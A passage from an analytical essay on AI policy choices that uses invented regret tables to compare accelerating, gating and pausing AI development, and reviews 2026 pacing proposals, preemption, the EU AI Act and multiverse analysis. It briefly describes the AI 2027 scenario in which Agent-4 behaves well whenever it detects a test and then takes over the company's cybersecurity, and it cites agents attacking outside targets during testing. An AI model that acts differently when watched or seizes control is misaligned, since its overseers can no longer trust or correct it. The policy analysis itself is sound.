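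Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), study how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises productivity but might turn out to cause a disaster. In their model, people learn about the danger over time, however much they use the technology, and some industries that have adopted it can't switch back if disaster comes. The best policy is to adopt gradually at first and speed up later. If the damage would be large and grow with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly.

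Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), considers the case where people discover AI's harms only by using it. They then learn nothing by waiting, and they find problems sooner by adopting AI faster. He finds that this generally favors faster adoption, especially when people can reverse it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that one assumption. A technology is worth 10 a year if it is harmless. If it is harmful, it causes a net loss of 30 in its first year of use, after which people notice the harm and stop using it. The government can adopt it now or wait a year, and the comparison covers six years.

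| Scenario | Adopt now | Wait a year | Regret of adopting | Regret of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, and time reveals it | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Harmful, and time reveals it | −30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Harmless, and only use reveals it | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Harmful, and only use reveals it | −30 | −30 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the government waits, learns nothing, adopts anyway and suffers the loss a year later. Someone who considers only the first two rows should wait, while someone who considers only the last two should adopt now. With all four rows, waiting is better by 10 to 30, but it would be worse if the loss from the harmful technology were less than 10.

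The example also shows that Gans's argument about learning by use favors full speed only when small trials don't reveal the harm and people can stop using the technology. Suppose the government could first try the technology on a tenth of the population, and the trial revealed any harm just as well as full adoption. With only the last two rows in the table, the trial's largest regret would be 9, against 27 for either adopting or waiting. If people could never stop using the technology, the loss of 30 would recur every year, and waiting would be the better choice even when only use reveals the harm.

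There is no reason to suspect either side of choosing its assumption strategically. Gans states plainly that the answer is sensitive to how regulators learn, and both papers make the assumption explicit, so other economists can replace it.

The evidence on AI doesn't settle which assumption is right, because harms differ in how easily they can be reversed once use reveals them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. Gans has this kind of failure in mind, and the hospitals could stop using the tool. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4 behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. By the time its behavior in real use reveals the problem, it runs much of the company, including its cybersecurity, and it may be too late for anyone to reverse the harm.

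## Options offered in AI policy arguments

AI policy debates usually compare only a few options, whose names are loosely defined, so advocates can influence a comparison by choosing and defining the policies in it, as well as by choosing the future scenarios.

### What a pause is

A *pause* is a deliberate halt to developing more capable AI systems while people keep using existing ones. This definition leaves open who stops, for how long, and what happens if someone carries on, and any judgment of a pause depends on all three.

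Real proposals differ widely. The open letter of 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date that would also ban research into better algorithms, though they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 letter, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. This proposal is hard to classify because development could resume after passing a test, as under Gated, but nobody knows how to pass the test yet, so for now it would work as a pause.

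Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how long a pause should last if one counts only the interests of people alive today. He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People now living have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would cut death rates to those of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If $x$ is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

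$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

so it does for any risk below about 97%.

That comparison omits the obvious third option of waiting until the launch is safer, which Bostrom adds next. Let $m_0$ be today's yearly death rate (1/40) and $m_1$ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Safety work shrinks the risk at a steady rate $r$. Waiting a little longer lowers the risk, but some people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. Rearranging Bostrom's formula shows that the two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

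$$P^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}.$$

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. That means waiting a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and about eight months if it starts at 20%. If safety work cuts the risk by 90% a year, the best wait from 50% is under two years, because the risk falls quickly. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, under the formula it is best to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk too little. A long pause is best only when the initial risk is high and safety work is neither very fast nor very slow.

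Bostrom then argues that the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Researchers can learn far more once they have the actual system to study, so he expects a burst of safety progress lasting weeks or months, then perhaps a year of fairly fast progress, then much less. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for between a few months and a few years once the system exists. He also models a plan close to Gated, in which the developer keeps testing and launches only when the results look good enough. This does better than fixing the launch date in advance.

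Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, as his subtitle signals. He shows that waiting decades could make sense if ordinary medicine were about to slow aging dramatically, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is. Less visibly, he also leaves out the option of holding back superintelligence while funding narrower medical AI. Anyone who favors a pause would want that option included, since it reduces the main drawback of waiting.

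Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. Haggstrom, a mathematician who fears that AI could kill him before he turns 65, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerationism. Bostrom's practical advice is to accelerate now and pause later, an option that neither accelerationists nor advocates of a pause usually list. He sums it up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and each camp can quote the half that suits it.

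### Harms that belong to failed pauses

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one that they need. Developers could move to less cooperative countries, or into military programs if the rules exempt national security. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the halt, making progress explosive when it ends. A short moratorium could become a permanent ban, and governments could build an oppressive system to enforce it.

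Supporters of a pause reply that many of these harms would come from failed pauses. They argue that AI development hasn't really paused if companies continue it in secret or abroad, and that a proper pause would also cover chips and algorithms. In their view, Bostrom has shown only that a pause might not work, which doesn't justify racing.

The reply deals with about five of the 14 harms, such as cheating, military exemptions and badly written rules. An analyst shouldn't score every pause as if everyone would evade it. But even a pause that works very well could lead to an oppressive enforcement system or a ban that never ends. People would also go on dying of diseases that a successful superintelligence might have cured.

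A government also can't guarantee that a pause will work, because whether other countries cheat is partly outside its control. Listing a successful pause as an option in a regret table is therefore a mistake, and cheating should be a scenario instead. Advocates of acceleration make the same mistake if they define their policy as fast development in which companies fix each danger in time, because they then exclude the Severe scenario without saying so.

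### Seven pauses and three verdicts

The next table replaces Pause in the AI table with different versions of it. The payoffs for Accelerate and Gated stay the same, as do the payoffs for Pause in Modest and Correctable. The new payoffs for Pause are invented, like the others.

| Version of Pause | Payoff in Easy, Severe, Rivalry | Regret of Accelerate | Regret of Gated | Regret of Pause | Verdict |
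|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country, several years | 40, 80, 25 | 80 | 50 | 65 | Gated |
| One country, a few months | 60, 70, 45 | 70 | 50 | 45 | Pause |
| International, several years | 40, 80, 60 | 80 | 50 | 60 | Gated |
| International, a few months | 60, 70, 65 | 70 | 50 | 40 | Pause |
| International, a few months, too early | 60, 35, 65 | 35 | 50 | 40 | Accelerate |
| International, permanent | 10, 80, 30 | 80 | 50 | 90 | Gated |
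| International, but evaded | 40, 35, 15 | 35 | 50 | 75 | Accelerate |

Even with an international agreement, the long pause doesn't score highest, because stopping for years still loses 60 points in the Easy scenario. With these numbers, the length of the pause matters more than who joins it. A permanent pause does even worse for the same reason.

If Pause is evaded or badly timed, Accelerate becomes the preferred option, as it does with other weak versions of Pause, because the best payoff available in the Severe scenario is lower.

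The one-country pause of a few months resembles the kind Bostrom finds relatively attractive, in which a leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. That kind of pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that nobody leads by more than a few months. If the one-country pause outlasts the lead and its payoff in Rivalry drops below 40, Gated ranks first again.

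Bostrom is more worried about a moratorium imposed by a single government, because it risks bureaucracy and military exemptions. A global ban could avoid some of those risks, but it is more likely to become permanent, since development couldn't continue anywhere else. He also describes a smaller deal, roughly the fourth row, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centers are idle.

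If nobody knows whether countries would keep an agreement, the analyst should include both possibilities as scenarios. Suppose Severe and Rivalry each have two versions, one in which countries keep a long international pause and one in which they evade it. The largest regrets are then 80 for Accelerate, 50 for Gated and 75 for Pause, so Gated wins. But Accelerate wins if an opponent of a pause lists only an evaded one, and Pause wins if a supporter lists only a short, successful one.

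### The dispute over pace in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they didn't ask for a stop or a pause. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes the statement as a request for mechanisms that governments could use later, without changing the pace now.

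Most lists of options leave out preparing to slow down. In the AI table, this would be a version of Accelerate that adds such preparation. If preparing lowered the payoffs only slightly in the other four futures, this option would beat Gated as long as it raised the payoff in Severe from 0 to more than 30. That may be hard, because governments would have to notice the danger and act on it before it is too late. Fortune calls the statement's wording careful and slightly vague, which probably helped people with very different views to sign it.

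The signatories wanted an international effort because no company can easily slow down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does, but both would do better if both stopped.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, the head of Anthropic presented his policy as "a middle way" between two mistakes (Amodei, 2026). Not building AI, he argued, would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that companies and governments in democracies agree on standards and limits, then seek a deal with countries such as China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic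 co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that pacing would not mean halting training and that Amodei wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and promised to admit outside evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Elon Musk said Amodei was right, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would limit misuse by customers, but would do less to prevent incidents like one Amodei cited, in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets while the company was testing them.

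Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. This is a good objection to an American slowdown that China ignores, but the employees had asked for an international effort, and Amodei's plan ended with one. Trump's objection addresses only the weakest version of the proposal, much as an opponent of a pause might list only a pause that gets evaded. He could fairly answer that an agreement with China might never come, and that Amodei wanted companies in democracies to start before it did.

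Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to his own company's delay of a model. The option he offers is for each company to decide for itself whether to slow down. Delays like Meta's show that companies will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but not that a company would accept a long delay while its competitors kept going.

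### Two proposals on one day

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and pacing of the frontier in general. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes the speed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to develop the next one. Public agencies or licensed testers could also block a model's training or release.

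Amodei still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". In a regret table, an undesirable option stays in the comparison and loses, but an infeasible one is removed. In the AI table, Gated beats Accelerate only while Pause is included, so persuading the government that a pause is impossible also weakens the case for Gated, the middle course. Amodei doesn't use regret, though, and with other payoffs Gated could beat Accelerate even without Pause in the table.

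Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) adds that smaller research projects continued, that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if security hadn't improved enough. A reader could reasonably call this a brief, partial pause by one company, in which case pausing is feasible, at least for weeks. Amodei's argument holds if "pause" means only a longer and wider halt.

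A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but neither company proposed stopping. Diario TI notes that the proposal relies on agreement among companies, gives governments no specific role, and doesn't explain who would check compliance.

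The next table sets these positions beside the restriction side's strongest one.

| Who | Favored option | Rejected option | Middle course left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employees | Build the means to slow down later | None | A limit that starts now |
| Amodei | Legal limits on pace | Stopping or pausing | An agreed pause with a fixed end |
| Altman and Brockman | Thresholds agreed among companies | Superintelligence beyond human control | Thresholds that governments enforce |
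| Trump | No slowdown | Slowing while China catches up | A slowdown that China joins |
| Zuckerberg | Each company chooses its own delays | An industry-wide slowdown | Shared rules for when to delay |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A ban with no end date | Building superintelligence soon | A halt with a fixed end |

The last column is a judgment about what each proposal contains, and several of these people would accept the missing option if someone offered it. For instance, Amodei's outline allows for waiting periods that regulators can extend, and an extended wait could become a pause.

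Critics also asked who would hold the power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unregulated race was the worst option but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and by the time of the second essay it had raised $81.3 billion. A leading company has an interest in rules that preserve its lead, though a six-week delay would also hurt it somewhat.

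Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam's objection that Amodei's regulator would be a single point of failure and that only the biggest companies could afford to comply. This is a fair objection to a licensing system, and it suggests another missing option, which is to exempt small developers from most of the duties.

### One national standard or fifty state laws

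In American law, *preemption* means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress had passed no general AI law, and states began writing their own. California's 2025 law, for example, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to draft a national standard that would override them, with exceptions such as child safety.

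Supporters of preemption present the choice as one national standard against a patchwork of 50 state standards. Their case has some merit because a company usually can't build a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state may in practice set the rule for everyone, including voters elsewhere who had no say. Big companies can pay lawyers to follow many different laws, and new companies often can't. Some supporters add that the burden would help China.

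Opponents answer that "one national standard" can mean no standard at all. The 2025 House ban would have blocked state laws without putting federal rules in their place. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed it in a letter to Congress. Opponents also argue that states can react faster than Congress and that a bad state law does less damage than a bad national one.

The two-way choice omits a *federal minimum*, a set of national rules that states may exceed. The federal minimum wage works this way, and federal medical privacy rules leave stricter state laws in place. Lawyers call such a law a floor, and a law that forbids states to go further a ceiling. Zvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei offers his five principles as a floor and opposes broad preemption.

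An invented example shows what the omission can do.

| Scenario | National ceiling | State laws only | Federal minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The federal rules cover the main harms | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| The federal rules miss a serious harm | 20 | 50 | 70 |

With only the first two options, the ceiling wins because its largest regret is 30, compared with 40 for state laws. Adding the federal minimum raises the ceiling's largest regret to 50, because the minimum lets states fix the harm that Congress missed. The minimum then wins with a largest regret of 20.

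Supporters of a ceiling can object that the 60 is too high, because a federal minimum would still let states add 50 different sets of extra rules and would give companies one more law to follow. If its payoff in that row were below 40, state laws would be the better option. How bad the patchwork is depends on what the states add. If one state requires a longer safety report than another, a company can write the longer one and send it to both, but this doesn't work when the states' requirements are incompatible.

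Defenders of state laws also leave out an option. They tend to describe preemption in its weakest form, as a ban on state action with no federal rules to replace it. A strict federal law that also replaced state laws might score 75 and 60 in the two scenarios. Its largest regret would then be 10, lower than that of any of the three options in the table. Whether Congress would pass such a law is a political judgment, but so is whether it would pass the federal minimum.

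Congress could also choose a narrower compromise. It could override state rules on how companies develop the most powerful models and leave states to regulate how employers, landlords or doctors use AI. It could also make preemption expire unless Congress renews it. Either option would let both sides keep part of what they want, but both are hard to fit into a slogan about one national rule or fifty state rules.

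### The European Commission's options for the AI Act

Official lists of options are easier to examine because governments publish them with reasons. In April 2021 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published an impact assessment with its draft of the AI Act. The assessment compared policy options with leaving the law unchanged.

| Option | What the EU would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Create a voluntary label for AI systems that meet certain standards |
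| 2 | Write separate rules for particular sectors or problems |
| 3 | Set binding rules for high-risk systems in all sectors |
| 3+ | Do the same, and encourage voluntary codes for other systems |
| 4 | Apply binding rules to every AI system, whatever its risk |

The Commission chose option 3+. It expected that high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would make up between 5% and 15% of all AI applications. It estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, not including the cost of checking compliance.

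Someone who suspects steering can point to option 4, which makes option 3+ look moderate because it would have put a spam filter under the same duties as a recruitment tool. The Commission had also proposed risk-based rules in a policy paper in February 2020, more than a year before it published the comparison, so the list of options may have served to justify a decision it had already made.

But an honest comparison could look the same as a steered one. Officials normally start with an idea and then test it against alternatives. The Commission scored each option for its effectiveness, its cost and its fit with other laws, so deleting option 4 need not have changed how 3+ compared with the weaker options. The Commission's internal review board rejected the first draft of the assessment and accepted a revised one, which suggests that the analysis was more than a formality.

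The more important omission, which may have been accidental, was that no option dealt specifically with the companies that make general-purpose models. All the options assumed that regulators could judge an AI system by its purpose, but a general-purpose model can write poems, screen job applicants and help with chemistry. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the European Parliament and national governments added duties for these companies, and the law that the EU adopted in 2024 includes those duties.

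### Britain's four options on copyright

In December 2024 the British government asked the public whether AI companies should be able to train their models on copyrighted works. It offered four options and said it preferred the last.

| Option | What the government would do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Leave the law as it is |
| 1 | Require a license in every case |
| 2 | Allow companies to copy works for training, with few restrictions |
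| 3 | Allow copying unless the owner objects, and make companies more open about what they use |

Option 3 falls between what most artists and publishers wanted and what many technology companies wanted, and it resembles the rule that the EU adopted in 2019. The outer options were also serious proposals. For example, the previous government announced something close to option 2 in 2022 and dropped it the next year after the creative industries protested.

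The government received about 11,500 responses. Of the people who answered through its online survey, 88% chose option 1 and only 3% chose option 3. These results show that the proposed compromise failed to satisfy the people it was supposed to protect, many of whom doubted that an individual writer or musician could keep track of every company and object to each one in time. The results don't measure public opinion, because people chose whether to respond and creative organizations had urged their members to do so. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

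The list also lacked another kind of compromise, in which companies could use any published work but would have to pay into a fund for its owners. Many European countries already compensate artists for private copying through a levy on blank discs and devices. Unlike option 3, such a scheme would guarantee payment but take away the owner's right to refuse. Artists might not have liked it any better, but the consultation's vote counts for the four options couldn't show this.

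### Whether a preferred middle option is a warning sign

A preferred option in the middle of a list is, by itself, very weak evidence of steering. An official who had weighed a policy fairly would usually include a weaker and a stronger option, and so would an official who wanted to make a favorite look reasonable.

A more useful question is whether anyone wanted the outer options. In the British case, powerful groups wanted options 1 and 2. Option 4 in the EU list is harder to take seriously, so the suspicion is a little stronger there. A critic can also replace the outer options with the best versions their supporters could write and see whether the preferred option still wins. For the AI Act, a stronger rival to option 3+ might have been rules for high-risk systems plus duties for the makers of general-purpose models, which is close to what the EU adopted.

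How officials respond when people reject their preference can also help show whether they were trying to steer the outcome. The Commission kept its risk-based approach after public comment, as one would expect whether the approach was sound or the Commission had already made up its mind. The British government abandoned its preferred option, which fits ordinary judgment better than a determined effort to steer, although officials may have tried to steer and failed.

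## Publishing the verdict for many scenario sets and menus

Outsiders can rarely tell why an official chose a particular list of futures or policies. The reason matters less if the government also publishes the verdicts for the other lists people have proposed. Readers can then see whether the choice of list affected the result and look up the verdict for the list they prefer.

### The procedure

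1. The analyst lists every scenario and every option that any party proposes, with the proposer's name.
2. The analyst sets the payoffs and publishes them before working out any verdict, so that nobody can adjust a number to rescue a favorite. If the parties can't agree on a payoff, the analyst runs the calculation with each side's figure.
3. The analyst finds the minimax-regret verdict for every combination of scenarios and options.
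4. The analyst publishes the verdicts, the decisive scenarios, and the smallest change that would flip the result.

Each verdict is easy to compute, but the number of verdicts grows quickly. Five scenarios form 31 non-empty sets and four policies form 11 menus of at least two, which gives 341 tables. Ten scenarios form 1,023 sets. Hardly anyone will read that many verdicts, so the last step matters most.

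Analysts who use Robust Decision Making, the method Mengesha recommends for AI policy, have a similar problem. They test their strategies and then pick out the scenarios that matter for the choice, as Lempert (2025) explains in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

### The 31 scenario sets

With the original three options, Accelerate and Gated each win 13 of the 31 sets, and Pause wins 5. The next table sorts the sets by whether they include Severe and Rivalry.

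| Severe included? | Rivalry included? | Sets | Accelerate wins | Gated wins | Pause wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| No | Yes | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| No | No | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **31** | **13** | **13** | **5** |

Gated wins all 8 sets that contain both Severe and Rivalry. Accelerate wins 13 of the 15 sets without Severe. Pause wins the set containing only Correctable, and Gated wins the set containing only Modest and Correctable.

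Most disagreements about which futures belong on the list therefore don't change the verdict. Two people who both accept Severe and Rivalry get the same verdict even if they disagree about the other three futures. If they both accept Rivalry but disagree about Severe, that disagreement alone decides between Gated and Accelerate. Easy matters most to someone who accepts Severe and rejects Rivalry, because Gated wins if Easy is included and Pause wins if it isn't. For someone who rejects both, adding Easy changes the verdict only in the two sets that Accelerate would otherwise lose, where it makes Accelerate win.

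In the full count, Accelerate never wins a scenario set that includes Severe, and Pause never wins one that includes Easy or Rivalry. The omissions described earlier are therefore the only ones that make either option win.

### Why the counts are not probabilities

The tie at 13 doesn't mean that Accelerate and Gated are equally good or equally likely to be right, because the 31 sets include some that nobody would defend, such as Modest on its own.

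The counts also depend on how finely the analyst divides possible futures into scenarios. Suppose the analyst splits Severe into two scenarios with identical payoffs, such as one where a company builds the dangerous system and one where an army does. Gated now wins 37 of the 63 sets, and Accelerate and Pause win 13 each. Gated's share has risen from 42% to 59% and Accelerate's has fallen from 42% to 21%, though nobody has learned anything new. An advocate could keep splitting scenarios until their preferred policy won most of the sets.

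Splitting doesn't change the conditions under which each policy wins. Gated still wins whenever the set includes Rivalry and either version of Severe. The conditions should therefore be the main result, with the counts in an appendix.

### Repeating the count for other menus

The analyst can run the same 31 sets without Pause, and again with Halt added to the original three.

| Menu | Accelerate wins | Gated wins | Pause wins | Halt wins | Ties |
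|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate, Gated | 21 | 6 | | | 4 |
| Accelerate, Gated, Pause | 13 | 13 | 5 | | 0 |
| Accelerate, Gated, Pause, Halt | 13 | 1 | 15 | 1 | 1 |

When Pause is not on the menu, Accelerate wins all 16 sets that include Rivalry, whether or not they include Severe. Accelerate and Gated tie at 30 in the four sets that include Severe and Easy but leave out Rivalry.

Adding Halt makes no difference to the 15 sets without Severe, because Halt is the best option only in Severe. Among the sets with Severe, adding Halt makes Pause the winner in all 12 that Gated had won. Gated then wins only the set of Modest and Correctable.

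For someone who accepts both Severe and Rivalry, the verdict depends entirely on the menu. Accelerate wins if a pause is impossible, Gated wins if a pause is possible but a halt isn't, and Pause wins if both are possible. For someone who rejects Severe, the menu rarely matters, because Accelerate wins on all three menus in 13 of the 15 sets without Severe.

### The smallest change that flips the result

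With all five scenarios and the original menu, Severe is the only scenario whose removal on its own changes the winner. Removing either losing option from the menu also changes it, and so does adding Halt.

Changing one payoff by more than 15 points can flip the verdict. Pause wins if Gated's score drops from 30 to below 15 in Severe or from 40 to below 25 in Rivalry, or if Pause's score rises from 80 to above 95 in Severe. For Accelerate to win, a single payoff has to move by more than 30 points.

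Changing one payoff at a time makes the verdict look safer than it is, because several payoffs could be wrong at once. In *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012) criticise modellers who vary one assumption at a time. They borrow a comparison with a scaffold of joined stairs, which can't be tested by shaking one stair at a time.

The verdict holds as long as no payoff in the AI table is wrong by more than 3.75 points. It would therefore hold if the true payoffs had been rounded to the nearest 5, but might not if they had been rounded to the nearest 10. If errors could reach 4 points, Pause could win, for example because the table slightly underrates it in Easy, Severe and Rivalry and slightly overrates its competitors there. If errors could reach 8 points, any of the three policies could win. A ministry that can't score outcomes to within 3.75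 points should say so next to the verdict.

### Sensitivity auditing

The scaffold comparison comes from a paper that introduced *sensitivity auditing*, a way of checking mathematical models that governments use to make policy. Ordinary *sensitivity analysis* changes a model's inputs to see which ones affect the answer most, and often only a few do. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing*, mention a Canadian model of land and water in which 4 of 100 inputs caused most of the variation in the output. Sensitivity auditing also checks how the modellers framed the problem, what they assumed without saying so, and who gains from the result.

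Sensitivity auditing has seven rules, which Andrea Saltelli and Silvio Funtowicz present as questions for an outsider to ask in their *Issues in Science and Technology* essay "When All Models Are Wrong". The questions start with "Who owns the model? What are the owner's interests?" Under other rules, the auditor looks for hidden assumptions, checks whether anyone has exaggerated or played down the uncertainty, and asks whether the model answers the right question. The European Commission recommends sensitivity auditing in its guidelines for impact assessments.

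Saltelli and colleagues describe how this worked in a Dutch case. In 2000 the Health Council of the Netherlands reported a fairly consistent link between childhood leukaemia and living near overhead power lines. The ministry asked the national public health institute how many cases the lines would cause if the link were causal. The institute estimated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, out of about 110 nationwide.

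Other researchers later found 35 assumptions in the calculation, some of which the institute had not stated. A workshop that included the institute's own experts ranked the assumptions by their likely effect on the answer and scored how well founded each one was. The most influential assumptions also had the weakest support. The top-ranked assumption was that power lines cause leukaemia at all, which the ministry had built into its question.

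The workshop also concluded that the worst problems were in figures the institute had taken from other fields before starting its own calculation. Publishing many verdicts wouldn't reveal such a problem, because all 31 verdicts in the AI table use the same payoffs. If those payoffs weigh lives against income wrongly, every verdict could be wrong. The count shows which rows matter, and an audit can find an assumption that all the rows share.

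Timing also affects whether people trust the result. The 2006 Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, counted harm to future generations almost as heavily as harm today. *When All Models Are Wrong* points out that the review's team tested how much this assumption mattered only after the economist William Nordhaus criticised it. Critics could reasonably wonder why the team had chosen it. A ministry that publishes alternative verdicts only after a rival group has calculated them will face the same question.

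### Multiverse analysis

A closer equivalent to the procedure in statistics is the *multiverse analysis*, which repeats a study's analysis with every defensible way of processing the data and reports all the results. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* and tried it on published research about whether women's religious and political views change over the menstrual cycle.

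The original researchers reported that on fertile days, single women were less religious and women in relationships were more religious. To get that result, they had to decide which days counted as fertile, how to estimate a woman's next period, who counted as single, and whom to leave out. Steegen and colleagues collected reasonable alternatives for each decision, mostly from the same researchers' other papers. For the first study, of 275 women, this gave 180 combinations, or 120 after they removed the inconsistent ones.

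The effect was statistically significant in only 7 of the 120 analyses of the first study, and in 88 of the 210 analyses of the second, which included 502 women. ("Significant" means that data this extreme would be unusual if there were no effect.) The original researchers had found the effect in both studies.

Steegen and colleagues also looked for the decisions that mattered most, much as an analyst would look for decisive scenarios. In the second study, counting women who had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner" as being in a relationship made most of the religious effect disappear. The rules for leaving women out made little difference. A clearer question about relationships would have cut the number of analyses by two thirds, to 40 in the first study and 70 in the second.

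For AI policy, the equivalent would be to fund research that could resolve the dispute over Severe. Evidence about how early dangerous behavior shows up in tests would help settle whether Severe belongs in the set and what its payoffs should be. Better forecasts of AI's ordinary benefits would be useful for other purposes, but they wouldn't change which policy ranks first in the full table.

Counts can mislead in software engineering research too. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reran a published study in 3,072 ways, and only six reruns (0.2%) reproduced the whole original result. The share is that low partly because a rerun had to match all four of the study's outcomes to count, and because in about a third of the reruns at least one statistical model couldn't be fitted to the data. It is more worrying that in another third at least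 one finding reversed direction.

Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, discuss what Hall and colleagues call the "illusion of probability", the tendency to think that the most common result is the most likely to be true. Hall's group proposes treating every result as possible, however rarely it appears, as long as the analysis behind it is justified. Rohrer and colleagues say few people find this attractive. The proposal suits minimax regret well, though, because that rule already gives every plausible future full weight.

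### When the list itself is slanted

Whoever chooses the list of alternatives can still slant it. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) acknowledges that researchers can selectively add or omit analyses, and proposes asking many people to suggest them.

Psychologists have had this dispute over teenagers and screens. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski ran many analyses on three surveys and concluded that digital technology had only a small association with teenagers' well-being. Jean Twenge and colleagues disagreed with some of their choices, ran their own set of analyses on the same surveys, and found a substantial negative association between social media and girls' well-being. Rohrer and colleagues cite this as a case where publishing many results failed to persuade. The results did show that part of the disagreement was about whether to study girls and social media separately.

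The procedure handles padding well, since duplicates change the counts but not the conditions. It also handles omissions if the people who care about a missing future can propose it. It is much weaker against extreme additions. Suppose restriction advocates add the escape from human control and acceleration advocates add the rival's permanent lead, both with the same payoffs as earlier.

| Extreme futures in the set | Sets | Verdict |
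|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31 | Varies, as before |
| Escape from control only | 32 | Pause in all |
| Permanent lead only | 32 | Accelerate in all |
| Both | 32 | Gated in all |

Once the set includes either extreme future, the original five make no difference to the verdict. Letting anyone add futures therefore gives an advantage to whoever proposes the most extreme one, and the argument shifts to which futures are plausible enough to include. Publishing the verdicts makes that argument visible but can't settle it, so the procedure needs separate rules for admitting futures.

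The US government has tried publishing results under several assumptions. In 2010 a federal working group estimated the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Cai (2025) notes in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* that the group used three discount rates. A higher rate gives less weight to future harm, and the estimates were about $35 at 2.5%, $21 at 3% and $5 at 5%. In 2017 the Trump administration disbanded the group. Its agencies then used rates of 3% and 7% and counted only damage inside the United States, which cut the estimates to a few dollars. Critics could easily see what had changed because the earlier estimates were public, but publishing them didn't prevent the change.

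### When the payoffs are in dispute

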